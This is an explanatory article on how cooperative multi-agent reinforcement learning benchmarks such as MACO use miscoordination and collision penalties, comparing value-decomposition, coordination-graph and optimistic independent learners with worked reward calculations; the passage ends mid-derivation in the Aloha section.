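# How cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning benchmarks are designed: collision penalties, congestion and rewards for joint success

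## Shared-reward tasks, the methods trained on them, and the MACO suite

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more numerical reward. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn together and all receive the same reward. *Deep Meta Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Hare and colleagues, 2025) lists warehouse robots, drone swarms and autonomous vehicles as applications, but researchers mostly compare training methods on benchmarks, which are small simulated tasks with fixed rules and a score.

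A cooperative benchmark should give high scores only to teams whose members coordinate their actions. Designers try to ensure this by penalizing an agent that acts without its partners, discarding the messages of two agents that transmit at once, subtracting reward for every attempt, or giving no reward until a whole group succeeds. Depending on the details of the task and the methods being compared, the score may measure coordination or something else, such as how much each agent can see.

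### The Dec-POMDP

Almost all of these tasks fit one formal model, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. A small example helps in reading the definition. Two warehouse robots have to lift a crate, which stands in the left or the right bay with equal probability. A lamp shows robot 1 the correct bay at the start and then goes out. Robot 2 cannot see the lamp, but after each step it sees which bay robot 1 went to. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Decentralized Training and Execution in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, builds the model from these parts:

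- a finite set of agents, here the two robots;
- a set of states, with a probability for each possible starting state. Here the state records which bay holds the crate and whether the lamp is lit;
- a set of actions for each agent. Each robot can pull in the left bay or in the right bay, and the choices of both robots together form a joint action, so there are four joint actions;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after a given state and joint action. Here the lamp goes out after the first step, and a successful lift ends the episode;
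- a reward function, which turns the state and the joint action into a single number for the whole team: 1 if both robots pull in the crate's bay, 0 otherwise;
- a set of observations for each agent, and a function that gives the probability of each observation;
- a horizon, which is the number of steps in an episode, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. Most authors need only one of the two.

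The team's return is the sum of rewards over an episode, possibly discounted. Each agent follows a policy, a rule that picks its action from its own history of observations and actions. The policy uses the history because the latest observation may omit information the agent needs. At the second step, for example, robot 1 has to remember a lamp that is now dark. Amato warns that policies based only on the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies with memory.

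With a horizon of one step, the robots can achieve an expected return of at most 0.5, since robot 2 has to guess. With two steps and no discount, they can reach 1. Robot 1 goes to the correct bay at once, which shows robot 2 where to go at the second step if it guessed wrong. Even in this toy task, the episode length determines how much return the team loses because robot 2 cannot see the lamp.

### From independent learners to central control

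Any single-agent method can train a team if each agent treats the others as part of its environment. Independent Q-learning does this with Q-learning, a method that estimates the return to expect after each action. Agent *i* keeps an estimate for each of its own histories *h* and actions *a*, and after every step it moves that estimate towards the reward it has just received plus the best value it expects next:

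$$Q_i(h_i,a_i) \leftarrow Q_i(h_i,a_i) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_i(h'_i,a') - Q_i(h_i,a_i)\,]$$

Here α is the learning rate, γ the discount factor and *r* the team's reward. The formula doesn't include the partners, although they help determine *r*. In the one-step crate task, robot 2's choice of "left" is rewarded a quarter of the time while robot 1 still moves at random, and half the time once robot 1 has learned to follow the lamp. The value robot 2 is trying to learn doubles, even though its own behavior hasn't changed. Researchers call this non-stationarity, and because of it independent Q-learning may never converge. Amato also notes that the method can still perform well.

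Independent PPO applies the same idea to proximal policy optimisation, a method that adjusts a policy directly. Each agent has a policy, which gives a probability for every action, and a critic, which predicts the return from the agent's own history. When an action leads to a higher return than the critic predicted, the update makes that action more likely. PPO limits the size of each update to keep the new policy close to the one that collected the data. Policy-gradient methods, which include PPO, have somewhat stronger theoretical support in this setting. Amato reports that under mild assumptions they converge to a local optimum, a joint policy that small changes cannot improve but that may still be poor.

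Centralised training with decentralised execution gives the learning algorithm everyone's information but leaves each finished policy with local information only. Its value-based versions try to learn the value of joint actions, whose number grows exponentially with the team. In Sensor, one of the tasks below, fifteen agents choose among nine actions each, which makes about 206 trillion joint actions at every step. Value decomposition avoids searching through them by building the team's value from one value per agent. Value decomposition networks (VDN, 2018) use a plain sum:

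$$Q_{tot} = \sum_i Q_i(h_i,a_i)$$

QMIX, from the same year, replaces the sum with a small neural network whose weights depend on the global state. QMIX constrains this network so that raising one agent's value never lowers the team's value. When each agent picks its own best action, the combination is then also the best joint action according to the learned function, so the mixing network is not needed after training.

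In multi-agent PPO (MAPPO), the agents keep separate policies, as in independent PPO, but during training the critic receives the global state or all the agents' observations. The critic predicts the return from this input instead of scoring every joint action, so MAPPO doesn't have to search for the best joint action. The critic is discarded after training.

A coordination graph keeps the per-agent values and adds a term for each pair of agents that an edge connects:

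$$Q_{tot} = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_i q_i(h_i,a_i) + \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{\{i,j\}\in E} q_{ij}(h_i,h_j,a_i,a_j)$$

*V* is the set of agents and *E* the set of edges. If every pair of Sensor's fifteen agents has an edge, there are 105 pairs with 81 action combinations each, or 8,505 pairwise values per step. With pairwise terms, agents can no longer choose separately, because the best action for one depends on the action of another. *Deep Coordination Graphs* (Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson, 2020) explains that the agents find the joint action by passing messages along the edges. In the usual algorithm, Max-Sum, an agent sends along each edge a score for each of its own actions, which is the sum of what has arrived from its other edges. The receiving agent gets, for each action it might take, the highest total that the sender's choice could add. After several rounds, every agent takes the action with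 the highest sum.

Max-Sum is guaranteed to find the best joint action only on graphs without cycles, and a graph that connects every pair of agents has many cycles. In *Cyclicity-Regularized Coordination Graphs*, Järnefelt, Kallel and D'Eramo (2024) tested Max-Sum on 1,000 random problems with eleven agents and three actions. When they removed edges until only a tree remained, Max-Sum always found the best action for that graph. When they removed the same number of edges by importance alone, which can leave cycles, it failed to find the best action in more than 5% of cases. A team can therefore choose the wrong action even when the values in its coordination graph are correct.

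Full central control treats the team as one agent that receives all observations and issues all actions. An optimal central controller never does worse than the best decentralised team, because it could copy that team's policies. In the one-step crate task, it earns 1 while the separate robots earn 0.5. A controller that has to learn can do worse, because the numbers of possible joint observations and actions multiply with every added agent. Amato points out that central control also assumes fast, free and perfect communication for as long as the team operates.

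### Where an advantage can come from

When one of these methods beats another on a benchmark, the reason may be that its agents have more information when they act. In the one-step crate task, robots acting separately cannot score above 0.5, however well they learn, but a single message from robot 1 would raise their score to 1. VDN and QMIX teams send no messages, whereas coordination graphs benefit from communication during execution. Their pairwise terms use the histories of both agents, and Max-Sum sends further messages at every step. *Context-Aware Sparse Coordination Graphs* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) cut the number of messages by 30% to 90%, depending on the task, by dropping the edges whose payoff varied least with the partner's action.

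A method may also outperform another because it can represent joint-action values that the other cannot. Suppose both bays hold a crate, so the robots earn 1 whenever they choose the same bay and 0 when they split up. VDN cannot represent these rewards because it adds a separate value for each robot, which forces the two matching outcomes to have the same total as the two mismatched ones. Here the totals are 2 and 0. QMIX cannot represent them either. If robot 1's value for "left" is at least as high as its value for "right", then the team's value for "left" must be at least as high whatever robot 2 does, which is false when robot 2 goes right. The reverse ordering fails in the same way. A single pairwise term can represent all four rewards exactly.

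The misfit may not reduce the team's reward. If random early choices lead both robots to favour the left bay, the data will consist mostly of successful lifts there, and "always left" becomes a convention, an arbitrary rule that works because everyone follows it. The misfit does more harm when the distorted values favour a worse joint action. *Non-Linear Coordination Graphs* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives a four-player example. Player 1 first chooses between a safe branch and a risky one. In the safe branch, the team receives 7 whatever anyone does. In the risky branch, the reward depends on how many players choose action B: 0 for none, −0.1 for one, 0.1 for two, 0.3 for three and 8 for all four. Since only the number of players choosing B matters, a sum of individual and pairwise terms reduces to a quadratic function of that number, and no quadratic passes through all five rewards.

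Kang and colleagues trained a standard deep coordination graph on this game for 5,000 episodes. It estimated the value of the risky branch at 5.85 and the safe one at 6.91, so the team would settle for 7. Their own method, which combines the same terms through a non-linear network, estimated the risky branch at 7.95 and chose correctly. Every agent saw the full state, and all actions during training were random, so both methods were trained on every combination. This rules out better information or exploration as the reason for the difference and leaves representation as the explanation.

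Exploration is the remaining source of advantage. Agents that try random actions independently seldom find a combination that needs all of them. If ten robots each chose between two bays at random, and all had to pull in the one that holds the crate, they would succeed on average once in 1,024 attempts. How an agent treats its partners' mistakes also matters. Distributed Q-learning, which Lauer and Riedmiller proposed in 2000, keeps an old estimate whenever a new one is lower, in effect assuming that a partner's random move caused the bad result. The agent has the same information and the same form of value function as an independent learner, but it judges actions by the best outcome it has seen.

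Relative overgeneralisation, the problem that papers in this field cite most often, involves both representation and exploration. A learner avoids the best joint action because its own part in that action earns a low average reward while its partners still act at random. Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to value functions that cannot distinguish the effects of different partner actions, while Kang and colleagues stress the partners' simultaneous exploration. The problem requires both conditions, so either a richer value function or better exploration can remove it. A score alone does not show which of the two a successful method provided.

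### Six older problems in one suite

Wang and colleagues assembled the Multi-Agent COordination benchmark (MACO) in 2021 to test their own coordination-graph method. They chose one task from the earlier literature to represent each of six types of problem, and made most of the tasks harder. They extended Gather and Disperse, which had been single-decision games, over multiple time steps. They also made the reward in Pursuit harsher and put more agents into Aloha and Hallway.

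Pursuit dates back to a 1986 Boeing technical report and Hallway to a 2020 paper. Järnefelt and colleagues describe all six problems as games that Castellini and others compiled in 2019, which cannot be right for Hallway.

- In Aloha, ten islands have messages to send by radio, and neighbours that transmit at the same moment spoil each other's transmissions.
- In Pursuit, ten predators roam a grid after wandering prey, and each capture takes two of them acting together.
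- In Hallway, agents move along separate corridors and have to reach a common goal at the same moment as the rest of their group.
- In Sensor, fifteen fixed sensors decide whether to pay for a scan, which earns something only if several of them scan the same moving target.
- In Gather, five agents have to meet at one of three places, and only those that start near the best one know which it is.
- In Disperse, twelve agents divide themselves among four hospitals, one of which needs a certain number of staff at the next step.

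Wang and colleagues first sort the tasks by whether they are factored, meaning that the team's reward splits into separate parts, each due to a few agents. Pursuit is factored because each prey brings its own reward, whereas Gather is not, because its reward depends on where every agent is. They then divide the factored tasks by whether a part involves two agents or more than two, and by whether the agents that need to coordinate stay the same. In Aloha the islands do not move, so the same neighbours interfere with each other throughout an episode, while in Pursuit the predators have to find new partners as they and the prey move. They divide the two non-factored tasks only by whether one fixed sparse graph could solve an episode. In Gather it could, since every agent can coordinate with one that knows the best place.

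The action counts in the table come from Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Organized Polynomial-Time Coordination Graphs*.

| Task | Agents | Actions per agent | Reward | Agents per part of the reward | Who must coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aloha | 10 | 2 | factored | two | static |
| Pursuit | 10 | 9 (in a version with 20 predators) | factored | two | dynamic |
| Hallway | 12 | 3 | factored | more than two | static |
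| Sensor | 15 | 9 | factored | more than two | dynamic |
| Gather | 5 | 5 | not factored | – | static |
| Disperse | 12 | 4 | not factored | – | dynamic |

Each type has only one task, and the tasks differ in many ways other than type. If a method does well on Sensor and badly on Aloha, the cause could be changing partners or larger groups, but it could also be the number of actions or the size of the penalties. The classification helps in choosing a varied set of tasks, but it is weak evidence about which property of a task makes a method fail.

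The suite separates the families of methods. When Järnefelt and colleagues ran all six tasks in 2024, VDN and QMIX performed very badly and every coordination-graph method did much better. VDN and QMIX were strong on two maps of the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a popular benchmark of small battles. Järnefelt and colleagues attributed the MACO failures to relative overgeneralisation. That is plausible for Pursuit and Gather, but their coordination-graph agents also exchanged messages while acting, so the methods differed in information as well as representation. Gupta and colleagues tested a newer method on Gather, Disperse, Pursuit and Hallway. It outperformed the earlier graph methods, but it also combines information from all agents before any of them acts.

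Scores from different papers may not be directly comparable, even when the task name is the same. Yang and colleagues used a harder version of Pursuit with twenty predators and ten prey, while MACO's version has ten and five. Wang and colleagues reported the median of eight training runs, while Kang and colleagues reported the mean of five.

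## Penalties for failed joint actions

A miscoordination penalty is a negative reward that a team receives when only some of the required agents act. In MACO, the Pursuit task penalises a predator that attacks alone, and the Gather task penalises a team that splits up. Such penalties make a task hard mainly through relative overgeneralisation, because an agent that does its part while its partners still act at random usually incurs the penalty.

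### The climbing game and the penalty game

Two small games from 1998 show the problem without movement or hidden information. In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Claus and Boutilier compared learners that ignore their partner with learners that estimate the value of joint actions. In their climbing game, two agents each make a single choice among three actions, and the pair receives the reward in the table.

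| | Agent 2: a | Agent 2: b | Agent 2: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: a | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 1: b | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 1: c | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The two agents receive the highest reward, 11, when both choose a. Against a partner that picks each action equally often, agent 1 receives on average −6.3 with a, −5.7 with b and 1.7 with c, and agent 2 receives −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7. Both therefore settle on c, the only action that never risks −30, and receive 5. Agent 1 can then raise the reward to 6 by switching to b, and agent 2 can raise it to 7 by also switching to b. If either agent then switches to a alone, the pair receives −30, so they reach 11 only if both switch at the same time.

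In the penalty game, a pair of agents receives 10 if both choose a or both choose c, 2 if both choose b, a penalty *k* if one chooses a and the other c, and 0 otherwise. With a partner who chooses at random, a and c each have an expected reward of (10 + *k*)/3 and b has 2/3, so b looks best when *k* is below −8. With a milder penalty the agents avoid b, but they still need a convention for choosing between a and c. Without one, they may choose differently and receive the penalty.

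Knowing the value of every joint action doesn't by itself solve either game. If agent 1 has learned the whole table of the climbing game and weighs each entry by how often its partner has chosen that column, it gets the same averages as before and still chooses c. The agents find the reward of 11 if they search the table together for its highest entry, as a central controller or a coordination graph does.

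The name for the problem came later, from research on coevolution, a technique that evolves several populations of partial solutions by testing them in combination. *Deep Coordination Graphs* credits the name to a 2006 paper by Panait, Luke and Wiegand. The problem is that an action like c, which does tolerably with many partner actions, wins out over an action that does very well with only one.

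### Gather and the five-agent climb game

Wang and colleagues based Gather on a climb game for any number of agents, taken from Wei and Luke's *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games* (2016). Each agent has three actions. The team receives 10 if all agents pick the best action, 5 if none do, and 0 if only some do.

With five agents, an agent that picks the best action needs all four partners to do the same. If the partners choose uniformly among the three actions, this happens with probability (1/3)⁴ = 1/81, so the best action has an expected reward of 10/81, or about 0.12. An agent that picks either of the other actions needs all four partners to avoid the best one, which happens with probability (2/3)⁴ = 16/81. Its expected reward is 80/81, or about 0.99, eight times as much. Even without a penalty, the climb game therefore steers independent learners away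 from the best action, because the highest reward requires all five agents to choose the same action, while the second-highest allows any mix of the other two.

In Gather, Wang and colleagues replaced the 0 for a split team with −5. In the one-step game this changes the two averages to

$$\frac{10 - 5\cdot 80}{81} = -\frac{390}{81} \approx -4.81 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{5\cdot 16 - 5\cdot 65}{81} = -\frac{245}{81} \approx -3.02$$

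The best action's average reward is now 145/81 below the alternative's, roughly twice the earlier gap of 70/81. Both averages fall steeply because an agent's partners can split the team, and so trigger the penalty, whatever the agent does. The penalty widens the gap only because the best action leads to a split in 80 of the 81 equally likely combinations of partner actions, compared with 65 for the alternative.

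For the same reason, the penalty hardly changes how reliable the partners have to become. Suppose each partner picks the best action with probability *q* and a split costs *p*. The best action is then the better choice when

$$(10+p)\,q^4 > (5+p)\,(1-q)^4$$

*q* has to exceed 0.457 without a penalty and 0.475 with *p* = 5. However large the penalty, the threshold never rises above one half. On this calculation, most of Gather's difficulty comes from the size of the group.

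The calculation also depends on whether agents must meet at the same wrong place to earn the 5, which anyone reimplementing Gather has to decide. Agents in the climb game receive 5 whenever nobody picks the best action, even if they split between the other two. In Gupta and colleagues' description of Gather, the 5 goes to a team whose members all reach "a non-optimal goal", which could mean that they have to meet at the same place. Under that rule, and without a penalty, the expected reward with random partners is 5/81 for a wrong place and 10/81 for the best place, so the best place looks better. Adding the −5 for a split that involves the best place changes these values to −320/81 and −390/81. The wrong place then looks better again, so in that version the penalty alone creates the relative overgeneralisation.

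Gather also adds a difficulty that the climb game lacks, because the best place changes at random between episodes and only some agents know it. A team that always meets at the same place would earn 10 in a third of the episodes and 5 in the rest, about 6.7 on average. To do better, the agents that know the best place have to influence the ones that don't. A method can therefore miss the full score in Gather even if it handles the penalty.

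### Pursuit and the break-even probability

In Pursuit an agent can avoid the penalty by never attacking, and here its size matters much more. Take a predator next to a prey. If it attempts a capture and its partner joins, the team earns *r*; if the partner doesn't join, the team loses *p*. Holding back earns nothing. Rewards that other predators cause elsewhere on the grid are the same either way, so they drop out of the comparison. If the partner joins with probability *q*, an attempt pays when

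$$q\,r - (1-q)\,p > 0, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad q > \frac{p}{r+p}$$

With a capture reward of 10 and a penalty of 2, an attempt has a positive average return only if the partner joins more than one time in six. A partner that chooses at random among six actions, one of which is to catch, joins exactly one time in six, so the average return is zero. MACO sets both the reward and the penalty to 1. This raises the threshold to one half, even though the penalty is smaller, because the threshold depends only on the ratio of penalty to reward. A random partner in MACO joins far less than half the time, since it can move in four directions, stay still or try to catch any of several prey.

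Böhmer and colleagues varied only the penalty and trained each method eight times at each setting. Eight agents hunt eight prey on a 10 by 10 grid, and each agent sees the 5 by 5 square around it. When two adjacent agents catch at the same step, they capture a prey for a reward of 10, and all three leave the grid. The agents can therefore make at most four captures, for a return of 40. An episode lasts at most 200 steps.

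Without a penalty, VDN did as well as a fully connected deep coordination graph. As the penalty grew, VDN's results varied widely between runs, and at −1.5 and beyond it failed completely, while the coordination graph kept reaching the best possible return. At −2, independent Q-learning, VDN and QMIX all ended with a return of 0. A team that never tries to catch anything earns 0, so the agents had learned to avoid the penalty by giving up the reward.

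The break-even rule predicts that VDN should tolerate larger penalties than it did. At a penalty of 1.5, a partner has to join at least 13% of the time for attempts to break even, and a partner in position that acts at random joins about one time in six. But in the usual scheme, each agent takes its best-known action most of the time and a random one with a probability that shrinks during training. Once a partner's best-known action is something other than catching, and half of its moves are random, it joins only one time in twelve, so attempts lose reward on average at any penalty above 0.91. The agents therefore have to discover that joint attempts are rewarded while they are all still exploring widely. Otherwise, the evidence against attacking keeps growing. This would also explain the large differences between VDN runs at intermediate penalties, where a few lucky early captures could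 decide the outcome.

Methods that can represent the value of joint actions did learn with a penalty of −2, but at different speeds. QTRAN, which trains a central value function on the actions of all agents, learned slowly, since eight agents with six actions each have about 1.7 million joint actions. A coordination graph with separate networks for each pair was also slow, because each pair had to collect its own experience of successful captures. Every run succeeded when the graph connected all pairs of agents. When it connected them in a line, a ring or a star, some runs came close to the best return and others ended at 0. Böhmer and colleagues suggest that in the failed runs the early captures happened between agents that shared no edge, so the graph could not represent the value of their joint action.

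### Representation, information and the choice of training data

Later results show that VDN and QMIX teams can sometimes learn the optimal policy when the penalty outweighs the reward, although Böhmer and colleagues conclude that agents which can't represent the value of joint actions cannot. VDN and QMIX can't represent the rewards of Pursuit correctly, but they can represent a policy that captures every prey it can, because each agent only needs to prefer catching when a partner is in position. Whether they learn that policy depends on which experiences their training emphasises.

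Weighted QMIX (Rashid and colleagues, 2020) gives more weight in training to joint actions that look good. *Potentially Optimal Joint Actions Recognition for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) refines this idea with a method called POW. POW trains a second network, which takes the whole joint action as input, to identify the joint actions that might be the best. The ordinary value decomposition then learns only from those. After training, the second network is no longer needed, and each agent acts on its own observations, as in QMIX or VDN.

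The first test of POW was a game with two agents and three actions each. The agents receive a shared reward of 8 if both choose A, but −12 if only one does. If both choose C, the reward is 7.9, and all remaining combinations give 0. As in Kang and colleagues' game, all actions in training were random, which rules out exploration as the cause of any difference. POW found the optimal action, A, while QMIX chose C, whose reward is only 0.1 lower.

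In predator-prey with penalties of 4 and 5, Huang and colleagues averaged each method's return over five runs:

| Method | Penalty 4 | Penalty 5 |
|---|---|---|
| VDN, QMIX | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted QMIX, "optimistic" version | 8 | 0 |
| Weighted QMIX, "central" version | 16 | 8 |
| ResQ, which adds a joint-action correction to the value | 40 | 0 |
| POW added to VDN or to QMIX | 40 | 40 |

The returns of 8 and 16 are one fifth and two fifths of 40, as they would be if one or two runs out of five solved the task and the others never attacked. POW solved the task with VDN's plain sum of individual values. If the reward for a capture is 10, as in Böhmer and colleagues' version, the break-even probabilities are 29% and 33%, about twice the one in six at which plain VDN already scored 0. So if coordination graphs beat VDN in this kind of task, that doesn't prove that the task needs them, or any messages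 between agents while they act.

Policy-gradient methods fail less abruptly. In *Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Li, Gupta and colleagues repeated the sweep with PPO on a similar grid, also with eight predators and eight prey. The prey tried to escape, and each step carried a penalty of 0.1, so an idle team slowly lost reward instead of earning 0. Agents with separate policies and a central critic, as in MAPPO, stalled early in training and then recovered, but ended below the best return.

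A policy that received the observations of all eight agents at once did much worse, earning a positive return only when there was no penalty. It had full information but could not commit two agents to the same attack, because it still chose each agent's action separately, as there are too many joint actions to list. Li and colleagues also blame the size of the combined observation. Their own method, which learns how much attention each agent should pay to each of the others and mixes the observations accordingly, reliably reached the best return at every penalty. As the penalty rose, its agents paid more attention to distant teammates. Li and colleagues report that when relative overgeneralisation occurs on this grid, all the predators typically crowd into a corner.

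### Gather and Pursuit in 2025

Gupta and colleagues (2025) ran nine methods on both tasks, four times each. Their own method, deep meta coordination graphs, starts with one copy of the complete graph for each agent. It learns how to weight and mix the copies, then multiplies the mixtures together so that one agent can influence another through intermediaries. The agents' observations pass along the resulting graphs, giving each agent a summary of what the others see. An ordinary deep coordination graph then uses these summaries to choose the actions.

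VDN and QMIX failed on both tasks, as they had in 2021. The other seven reached these final scores, with Pursuit measured in captured prey:

| Method | Gather: wins | Gather: episodes to peak | Pursuit: captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep meta coordination graph | 98% | 180,000 | 4.6 |
| Deep coordination graph | 78% | 200,000 | 4.4 |
| Context-aware sparse graph | 67% | 1,000,000 | 3.5 |
| Non-linear coordination graph | 99% | 1,000,000 | 3.0 |
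| Implicit coordination graph, with QMIX | 97% | 800,000 | 0 |
| VAST (values for sub-teams) | 85% | 850,000 | 0 |
| GACG (learned groups of agents) | 83% | 650,000 | 0 |

MACO's ten predators leave the grid in pairs, so they can make at most five captures. For the implicit coordination graph, Gupta and colleagues combined Li and colleagues' way of mixing observations with QMIX instead of PPO. These agents shared information freely while acting, and they won 97% of the time in Gather but caught nothing in Pursuit. All four methods that caught prey have separate value terms for pairs of agents, and the three that scored 0 do not. The 97% in Gather suggests that success there depends mostly on sharing information, as one would expect when only some agents know the meeting place. Gupta and colleagues also found that putting their own information-mixing module in front of QMIX clearly improved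 its results in Gather.

Pursuit therefore mostly tests whether a method can learn despite a penalty, while Gather mostly tests whether its agents can share what they see, even though papers often explain failures on both by relative overgeneralisation. Four runs per method is a small sample, but the difference between 0 and 4.4 captures is probably far larger than the variation between runs.

Smaller differences in such tables are less reliable. Wang and colleagues, who developed the context-aware sparse graph, reported in 2021 that it scored 99% on Gather and 4.83 on Pursuit, but Gupta and colleagues later reported 67% and 3.5. They used one threshold for removing edges, whereas Wang and colleagues had tuned the share of removed edges to each task, 30% in Gather and 70% in Pursuit. In the 2021 experiments, even graphs with randomly chosen edges averaged more than 4.7 captures in Pursuit.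 Pursuit separates methods with pairwise values from methods without them, but it provides little evidence about which pairwise method is best.

The new method also takes longer to train. In Pursuit it took 24 hours to reach its peak, twice as long as the plain deep coordination graph, and made 0.2 more captures. The extra time helped more in Gather, where the plain graph stopped at 78% after an hour and a half and the new method reached 98% in nine hours. Doubling the width of the plain graph's pairwise networks improved its results but did not close the gap.

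Pairwise values can lose their advantage when there is no penalty. On almost all the StarCraft maps that Böhmer and colleagues tried, their coordination graph did about as well as VDN, and they concluded that the benchmark very probably doesn't cause relative overgeneralisation. Gupta and colleagues found that QMIX beat both their own method and the plain coordination graph on a map from SMACv2, the successor benchmark with more randomness.

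### Repairing independent learners

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Gupta and colleagues included an independent learner designed to cope with exploring partners. Several exist, and all of them change how an agent reacts to disappointment. Let δ be the term in brackets in the update rule for independent Q-learning, the difference between the new evidence and the current estimate. The ordinary rule adds αδ whether δ is positive or negative, so the estimate drifts towards an average over everything the partners do. Distributed Q-learning never lowers an estimate:

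$$Q_i(h_i,a_i) \leftarrow \max\{\,Q_i(h_i,a_i),\; r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_i(h'_i,a')\,\}$$

If the estimates start low, the size of the penalty no longer matters. After taking part in one capture, a predator values an attempt at the full reward, no matter how many later attempts fail. In the five-agent climb game, the estimate for the best action rises to 10 the first time all the agents choose it, and the estimates for the other actions never exceed 5. Agents choosing at random still need 243 attempts on average to find that combination.

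When two joint actions are equally good, the agents could still choose parts of different ones, since each sees only its own values. The method therefore has each agent store the action that last raised its estimate and keep choosing it. Amato notes that with this addition the method finds an optimal joint policy in the limit if the agents see the full state and rewards and transitions are deterministic.

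A distributed learner fails when rewards are random, because it cannot tell a partner's mistake from bad luck. Böhmer and colleagues built a second hunting task in which a single agent can catch a prey, and a coin toss at every step decides whether the catch earns 1 or −1. An agent that can't see the coin gains nothing on average from catching. A distributed learner would value the catch at 1 after the first time it earned that reward, and would never revise the estimate.

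The same problem arises in Gather without any coin. For an agent that doesn't know the best place, each place gives a reward of 10 in some episodes and 5 in others, so the best result it has seen is 10 for all three. Storing the first successful action only partly helps. The team would split, because the uninformed agents would keep going to the place where the team first received 10, while the informed ones would go to the place they know to be best.

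Hysteretic Q-learning, which Matignon and colleagues proposed in 2007, is a compromise. It raises estimates at the normal learning rate α and lowers them at a smaller rate β:

$$Q_i(h_i,a_i) \leftarrow Q_i(h_i,a_i) + \begin{cases}\alpha\,\delta & \text{if } \delta > 0\\ \beta\,\delta & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With β equal to α, this is independent Q-learning, and with β equal to 0 it is distributed Q-learning. Its effect on Pursuit follows from the break-even rule. The estimate for an attempt settles where the upward and downward steps balance, and it is positive when

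$$q > \frac{\beta p}{\alpha r + \beta p}$$

The learner in effect multiplies the penalty by β/α. If β is a tenth of α, MACO's threshold drops from 1/2 to 1/11, which a partner that still explores a good deal can reach.

Groups of five agents need far more optimism. In the climb game with the −5 penalty and random partners, the same setting gives the best action an estimated value of −3.3 and the others 2.1. The best action has the highest value only if β is less than about 1/148 of α. At that ratio, the learner is close to distributed Q-learning and similarly mistakes lucky rewards for good actions.

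If the second-best meeting place paid 15 a third of the time and nothing otherwise, it would still average 5. A hysteretic learner would overvalue it even if the whole team went there every time, and would rank it above a guaranteed 10 unless β were more than a quarter of α. No single ratio of β to α meets both requirements. More generally, Palmer, Savani and Tuyls (2018) state that hysteretic learning deals with miscoordination but leaves agents vulnerable to misleading random rewards.

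Lenient learning makes the optimism temporary. Panait, Sullivan and Luke (2013), in *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning*, describe agents that ignore many low rewards early in training and fewer later on. In the version that Amato gives, every pair of history and action has a temperature *T*, which starts high. An agent always accepts good news. It ignores a negative δ with probability

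$$1 - e^{-K\,T(h_i,a_i)}$$

and otherwise makes the ordinary update. The constant *K* sets how forgiving the agent is overall. When *K* times *T* is 2, the agent ignores about 86% of disappointing results, and when it is 0.1, about 10%. After each update, *T* shrinks by a fixed factor. An action that an agent has tried often therefore ends up with an honest average, and by then, if all has gone well, its partners have stopped acting at random. The estimate for a lucky coin toss would come back down to 0.

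Lenient learning works only if the temperature cools at a rate that suits the task. In the five-agent climb game, an agent that tries the best action sees all four partners join it once in 81 tries on average. If each try lowers the temperature by 1%, the temperature falls to 44% of its starting value over those 81 tries, and the agents still have to settle on the action together. Cooling too fast turns lenient learners back into ordinary independent learners while their partners are still acting randomly, while cooling too slowly leaves them treating lucky rewards as typical for much of training. Larger groups and noisier rewards make the right schedule harder to find.

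The evidence for lenience comes mostly from small games. In *Theoretical Advantages of Lenient Learners*, Panait, Tuyls and Luke (2008) modelled the learning dynamics with equations from evolutionary game theory and mapped which starting points lead to the best outcome in two coordination problems. Wei and Luke compared their lenient algorithm with other published algorithms on cooperative games, some with random rewards and transitions, and it ranked in the top group more often than any other. Their results are the strongest support for lenience because the tests included both noise and games where the best action has a low average reward.

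Storing the temperatures becomes a problem in larger tasks. If agents see only part of the state, each combination of history and action needs its own temperature, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the episode. Palmer and colleagues applied lenience to deep Q-learning by grouping similar states with a neural network and giving each group its own temperatures. Their version performed well on tasks in which agents carry objects together, but those agents saw the full state. MACO's agents see only part of it, so similar histories would have to share temperatures instead.

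## Collision penalties on shared channels and between moving agents

A collision penalty applies when members of a team use the same radio channel or the same spot at the same moment, whereas the penalties in Pursuit and Gather apply when members fail to act together. Designers add collision penalties because many tasks would otherwise need no coordination. If ten robots have ten separate destinations and can drive through one another, each can take its own shortest path, and the task splits into ten single-agent problems. In *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Intelligent Information Aggregation*, Nayak, Choi and colleagues (2023) used a task called Target, in which every agent has its own preassigned goal. They note that the agents need to coordinate only to avoid collisions.

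### Aloha

In MACO's Aloha task, ten islands are arranged in a 2 by 5 array. Each has a queue of radio messages that starts with one and holds at most five. At every step, an island either sends a message or stays silent, and a new message arrives with probability 0.6 if the queue has room. The team earns 0.1 for each message that gets through. If two neighbouring islands send at once, the team loses 10 and both islands have to send again. Each island sees only its own position and queue length.

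Wang and colleagues took the islands from Oliehoek's 2010 book on planning for teams, and they point out the similarity to a broadcast-channel problem that Hansen, Bernstein and Zilberstein proposed in 2004. In that problem, two stations share one channel and the team earns 1 for each delivered message. A collision wastes the step but carries no other penalty.

The charge of 10 changes the problem a great deal. Take an island with a message to send and one neighbour that sends with probability *q*. Let *r* be the reward for a delivered message and *p* the charge for a collision. If the neighbour is silent, sending earns *r*. If the neighbour also sends, the team pays *p* and loses the *r* that the neighbour's message would have earned. Sending therefore pays when

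$$(1-q)\,r > q\,(r+p), \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad q < \frac{r}{2r+p}$$

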